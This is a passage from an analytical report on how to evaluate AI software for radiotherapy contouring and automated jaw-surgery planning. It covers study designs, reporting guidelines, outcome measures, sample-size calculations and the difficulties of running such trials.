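| Shadow study | How the software copes with patients as they arrive | Whether patients would do better |
| Blinded choice between plans | Whether clinicians would use the software's plan | Whether they chose the better plan |
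| Supervised first use | Practical problems and user errors | Rare harms, or benefit over the usual plans |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on patients, time or cost | Rare faults |
| Monitoring after adoption | Rare faults and gradual decline | Whether the software caused a change |

Researchers testing software on past cases can make it look good by choosing easy patients or by picking the most flattering measure afterwards. In the Mayo Clinic contouring trial described earlier, Lucido, DeWees and colleagues guarded against both by choosing varied test scans and publishing their protocol before recruiting staff (*Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk*, 2023). They also never gave an oncologist the same patient twice. By contrast, in studies listed in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use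 of autocontouring software*, the same doctors outlined a patient by hand and corrected the software's version a few weeks later, when they might still have remembered the case.

In ARCHERY, the shadow study, Aggarwal and colleagues used each patient's scan for both a human plan and an automated one. Differences between patients could not distort the comparison, so the study did not need randomisation.

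In a blinded choice, the treating doctor picks a plan without knowing how it was made. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiation Therapy Planning* used this method for adults and children with brain tumours. Each patient had one software-assisted plan and one or two manual ones. The oncologists accepted 94% of the software-assisted plans and 93% of the manual ones. This stage is useful because doctors may choose differently, as they did in Toronto, once the patient is waiting for treatment.

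Supervised first use is riskier for an automated jaw planner than for radiotherapy software, because a surgeon cannot undo a cut. A team could start with repairs of short gaps at the side of the jaw and have an engineer also plan each case in the usual way. Ordering cutting guides for both plans would give the surgeon a backup in the operating room.

### Where IDEAL and the reporting guidelines fit

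New operations often spread without proper tests. In 2009 a group of surgeons and trial specialists proposed testing them in five stages, called IDEAL (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study). A surgeon tries an idea on a handful of patients, then refines it on a few dozen. During exploration, several hospitals agree on a standard version and measure how quickly surgeons learn it. Assessment normally means a randomised trial, and long-term study means a registry that can reveal late or rare harm. A later version for devices adds a stage before the first patient is treated, and automated jaw planning is still at that stage.

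IDEAL helps a team decide which study to run next. The other three guidelines are checklists of what to report. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies in which clinicians use AI on real patients, so it fits supervised first use. It covers users' training, errors, and changes to the software during the study. SPIRIT-AI (2020) is for the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for their published results. Both cover the software version, how staff handle poor-quality scans, and what part people play in the final decision.

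A completed reporting checklist makes a study easier to judge but does not strengthen its design. Lucido and colleagues supplied a completed CONSORT-AI checklist, but their trial randomised oncologists reviewing old scans, so it could not measure any effect on patients.

### What to measure

| Measure | Radiotherapy | Jaw surgery | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Oncologist would use the plan | Surgeon would use the plan | Before treatment |
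| Technical result | Dose to target and organs | Resection margin, accuracy of cuts | Before radiotherapy, or within weeks of surgery |
| Recovery | Mouth sores, dry mouth | Bone union, exposed plates | Weeks to a year or more |
| Daily life | Swallowing, speech | Swallowing, speech, chewing | Months to years |
| Cancer | Recurrence, survival | Recurrence, survival | Usually two to five years |
| Resources | Staff time, cost per plan | Operating time, wait for surgery, cost | During treatment |

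Some of these outcomes are easy to improve by making another worse. A surgical program could produce clear margins by removing more jaw, and a radiotherapy program could spare a salivary gland by treating less of the target. A trial should therefore report margins together with the amount of jaw removed, and gland dose together with target coverage. For a jaw planner, the trial should also count bone margins separately, because most of the close margins in Groningen were in soft tissue.

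Survival is a poor main measure for trials of most planning software. Many deaths have causes unrelated to the plan, and a slightly better plan is unlikely to change survival enough for a trial of affordable size to detect.

The time saved depends on whose time a trial measures. In the trial by Lucido and colleagues, most of the saving came from the 2.3 hours that an assistant had spent on each first draft. The oncologists' time fell by 35%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 91% reduction to a 39% increase, so a hospital that is short of oncologists can't count on that saving.

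NICE has calculated how much time contouring software must save to cover its cost. If a senior radiographer does the contouring, the most expensive product (£50 per plan) must save about 47 minutes per plan, and the cheapest (£4) must save four. Staff in Bergen saved 38 minutes per head and neck patient, which would not cover the cost of the most expensive product.

### When an early measure can replace a later one

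Trials finish sooner if they can use an early measure, such as radiation dose, in place of a later outcome, such as dry mouth. The early measure must predict the outcome, and changing the measure must also change the outcome. A patient with a large tumour may receive more radiation to the throat and also swallow badly because of the tumour itself, so dose would predict swallowing even if lowering the dose did not help. The best evidence that dose can replace a later outcome comes from randomised trials in which the group given a lower dose did better.

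Trials of proton therapy come close to this test, since protons usually deliver less radiation to healthy tissue than X-rays do. In Britain's TORPEdO trial, throat cancer patients treated with protons showed no significant difference from those treated with X-rays in swallowing, use of feeding tubes or quality of life a year after treatment, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *IMRT Matches Proton Therapy for Throat Cancer in Phase III Trial* (2025). Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (MSK) reports that 7.5% of head and neck patients treated with protons had severe mouth sores, compared with 22.2% of those treated with X-rays. These results don't contradict each other, because the patients and outcomes differed. A lower dose may reduce early soreness without changing how well someone swallows a year later.

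Dose was an even weaker guide to symptoms in *Dosimetric equivalence of deep learning prostate contours after LDR brachytherapy* (Archambault, 2026), which studied patients with radioactive seeds implanted in the prostate. On average, doses calculated from software's outlines matched those from an expert's, but they were close enough in only 56% to 90% of patients, depending on the measure and the model. Among 380 of the patients, adding 11 dose figures to basic clinical information did not improve predictions of urinary symptoms at any point over five years, whether the figures came from the expert's outlines or the software's. Most of these patients probably received similar, well-planned doses, so much higher doses could still cause harm.

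When the parotid dose is near the gland's limit, it is still a reasonable substitute for measuring dry mouth. A high dose to the spinal cord is enough reason to reject a plan without waiting for paralysis to confirm the danger. In jaw surgery, a positive bone margin is a useful early warning of recurrence, but the bone contact predicted by OsteoOpt++ is not yet a substitute for measuring healing.

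### How many patients a trial needs

The Groningen team accepted all 78 of its software-based proton plans, but the true rejection rate may not be zero. If reviewers would reject a share p of such plans in the long run, the chance of 78 acceptances in a row is (1 − p)⁷⁸. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/78) = 0.038

So the true rejection rate could be as high as about 3.8%, or 19 plans a year at a hospital that makes 500. A simple approximation of this upper bound is 3 divided by the number of plans. A team would need 299 acceptances in a row to bring the bound below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. Even then, a plan with a fault that no reviewer noticed would count as accepted.

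A trial comparing treatments needs many patients too. Planning software may be worth having if it saves time and patients do no worse, so the natural design is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether results are worse by more than a chosen margin. If a share p of patients do well in both groups, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The 1.96 gives software at most a 2.5% chance of passing if it is worse than usual planning by the full margin, and the 1.282 gives it a 90% chance if it is just as good.

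Suppose a patient counts as doing well if the rebuilt jaw has fully joined after a year, and the margin is 5 percentage points. If 90% of patients do well, n is 10.51 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 757 patients per group. If 80% do well, n is about 1,345.

Few hospitals do enough jaw repairs for a trial of this size. Groningen's study of computer-planned surgery covered 111 patients in a decade. At that rate, 20 similar hospitals would need almost seven years to enrol 1,514 patients, even if every patient agreed to take part. A margin of 10 percentage points would reduce each group to about 190 patients, but software could then pass the trial even if the jaw failed to join in nearly one more patient in every ten.

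A trial can use fewer patients if it measures outcomes on a scale, because a score carries more information than a yes or no. Looking for a difference of half a standard deviation in swallowing scores, for example, takes only about 85 patients per group. To study uncommon failures, surgeons will have to pool their results in a registry that includes conventionally planned patients, and accept that the groups may differ.

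### Randomised trials of contouring and radiotherapy planning

| Trial | Randomised | Main measure | Result or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucido and colleagues | Oncologists reviewing past head and neck scans | Contouring time | 76% less in total |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | 23 hospitals, with 97 oncologists outlining past head and neck scans | Overlap with experts, drawing time | Better overlap and less time for most organs |
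| Mayo Clinic planning trial | 204 head and neck patients | Swallowing | Completed, no results found |
| LOCATOR | 444 breast cancer patients planned | Unacceptable contours | Recruiting in January 2026 |

Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*, studied how oncologists in low- and middle-income countries outline organs. Before any teaching, those who started from software's outlines had higher Dice scores for five of eight organs, by 0.02 for the jaw and up to 0.10 for the mouth. They also spent 6.6 minutes less drawing the jaw. But the timer ran only while the user was drawing with the mouse, so it left out time spent looking at the scan, which is much of a reviewer's work. Rasmussen and colleagues call for clinical trials, but they also suggest that the method is safe, which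 is too strong a claim for a study of organ outlines on old scans.

The Mayo Clinic planning trial comes closest to directly testing benefit in head and neck cancer. Patients rate their own swallowing three months after radiotherapy. According to trials.co's *Randomized Evaluation of Machine Learning Assisted Radiation Treatment Planning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, a planner in the software group drafts a plan, RapidPlan lists possible improvements, and the planner amends the draft. The trial therefore tests advice to a human planner, and a good result would not justify letting software make the whole plan.

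With about 102 patients per group, the trial could miss a modest benefit. If the swallowing scores had a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points, but would probably miss a difference of 3 or 4 points. The main analysis includes only patients who answer the questionnaire on time, so if the sickest patients don't answer, the worst swallowing problems could go uncounted. Biotech Hunter gives 16 December 2025 as the completion date and ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial as completed, but searches in early December 2026 found no published results.

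LOCATOR, an Australian trial, mainly tests contour quality. It compares manual contours with software contours that an oncologist has corrected, according to MedPath's *Locally Optimised Contouring With AI Technology for Radiotherapy*. The main measure is the share of contours that score 1 or 2 on MD Anderson's five-point scale. The researchers will also record side effects for up to five years. Three patients receive software-assisted contours for every one who receives manual contours, which gives staff more practice with the software but makes the comparison less precise. With this split, 444 patients provide about as much information as 333 split evenly. Decentrialz still listed the trial as recruiting in January 2026.

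Larger studies have been done without random assignment. *A prospective multicenter trial of deep learning auto-segmentation for organs at risk* (2026) collected scans from 500 patients with chest or breast cancer at five centres, and 37 physicians outlined organs with and without software. The planned Canadian trial in jaw surgery will test plans that people make on a computer, not plans made by an algorithm.

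### Why these trials are hard to run

Surgeons know whether they are using a cutting guide, so researchers cannot blind them in a trial of guides against freehand cutting. A trial of automated plans against human ones is easier to blind, because both lead to the same kind of guide. The surgeon could check a plan without knowing whether software or a person made it, and the pathologist and the radiologist judging the healing need not know either. The Mayo planning trial did not blind anyone, although patients' expectations can affect how they rate their own swallowing.

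Staff also need time to learn new software. The Mayo team dealt with this by changing the odds of assignment during the trial. The ratio of patients assigned to usual planning to those assigned to software is 3 to 1 in the first third of the trial, 1 to 1 in the middle third, and 1 to 3 in the last third. Planners therefore handle most of their software cases after some practice.

The drawback is that patients in the software group are treated later on average. Suppose better nursing raised everyone's swallowing scores by 3 points in the middle third of the trial and 6 in the last, and the software had no effect. The software group would still average 2 points higher. Comparing patients within each third removes this false benefit. The Mayo team plans a secondary analysis that accounts for when patients joined, but with this design it would be safer to do this in the main analysis.

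The software in LOCATOR changes during the trial. The team trains the first model on 45 past patients and retrains it after every 20 to 50 new ones, which could mean 8 to 22 updates. The result will therefore apply to the practice of retraining on local patients rather than to any one version. If oncologists leave part of each error uncorrected, as the physicians in Essen did, retraining may also teach the next model to repeat the remaining error. A trial could limit this risk by accepting an update only if it does better on a fixed set of scans that experts outlined without seeing the software's outlines.

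Planners who use the software for one patient may plan the next one differently by hand. The Mayo registry entry acknowledges this, and it would make the two groups' results more alike. Researchers can avoid it by assigning whole hospitals to one method, as Rasmussen and colleagues did, but patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. The number of patients has to rise by a factor of

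1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients per hospital and r is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. With 50 patients per hospital and an r of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and the 1,514 patients in the earlier example become about 3,000.

Finally, a trial of reviewed plans measures the software and its reviewers together. Hospitals need that combined result because they will use both, but careful reviewers could make poor software look safe, and the result might then not hold at a clinic where one tired oncologist checks every plan. Researchers should save each plan before anyone edits it, to see what the reviewers changed. In Rasmussen and colleagues' study, oncologists accepted 24% of the software's outlines without edits, and only 30% of those were closer to the experts' version than the group's average for that case. The oncologists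 were evidently not concentrating their edits on the worst outlines. The IAEA's *The Potential of AI-assistance and Explainability for Contouring of Tumors* describes a study of at least 80 oncologists that will examine how software influences tumour outlines, where such influence matters more.

### Does every program need a randomised trial?

The weaknesses already described in expert review, before-and-after comparisons and dose figures are an argument for a randomised trial of every program. Randomised trials of radiotherapy software can also be quick. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) describes one at Duke University that enrolled patients for six months. Software identified patients likely to need emergency care, and half were assigned an extra weekly check-up. The share needing emergency or hospital care fell from 22.3% to 12.3%. But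 emergency visits are common and happen within weeks, whereas a recurrence caused by a badly placed contour may take years to appear. Even this short trial took about six and a half hours of staff time a week to find patients and run the software.

The main objection to requiring a 1,500-patient trial for each contouring product, and another after each major update, is that it would be disproportionate. It would keep useful software out of clinics for years, and a physician can see and correct a bad outline before treatment, which isn't possible with a bad drug. NICE's *Approach to evidence generation* accordingly suggests before-and-after studies for contouring software, covering time, edits, dose and adverse events. Such studies are a sensible way to measure time but a poor way to detect harm, and NICE had identified no relevant evidence on adverse effects for any of the nine products it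 recommended. Companies had three years from September 2023 to fill the gaps in evidence, and searches in early December 2026 found no published review of what they had collected.

The evidence required should depend on what the software decides and whether someone can spot and reverse a mistake. For outlines of healthy organs, a shadow study, a test with planted errors and continued monitoring are enough. Software that designs the dose also needs a blinded comparison for each type of tumour. A company that says its plans reduce side effects should have to show this in a randomised trial, because reviewing the plans or their dose figures cannot confirm that claim.

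Software that decides how much tissue to treat or remove needs the most evidence, because treating too little leads to a recurrence that no reviewer could have foreseen from the plan. It may be better to test the rule the software applies than the software itself. TrialX's *CTV Delineation Based Solely on Geometric Expansion From GTV in Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* describes a randomised trial of a clinical target volume made only by expanding the visible tumour. If this proves safe, any program that applies the same rule would need only a check that it measures correctly, and updating it would not require a new trial.

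An automated jaw planner falls between these cases. The surgeon can inspect the proposed repair before cutting the bone, but cannot reverse it afterwards. Its developers should start with closely supervised operations at several hospitals and record every change that surgeons make. If they want to claim better healing or function, they should then run a randomised trial against human planning. If they claim only to save planning time, a registry that tracks bone union and failed transplants would be a reasonable substitute for a trial that might take most of a decade.
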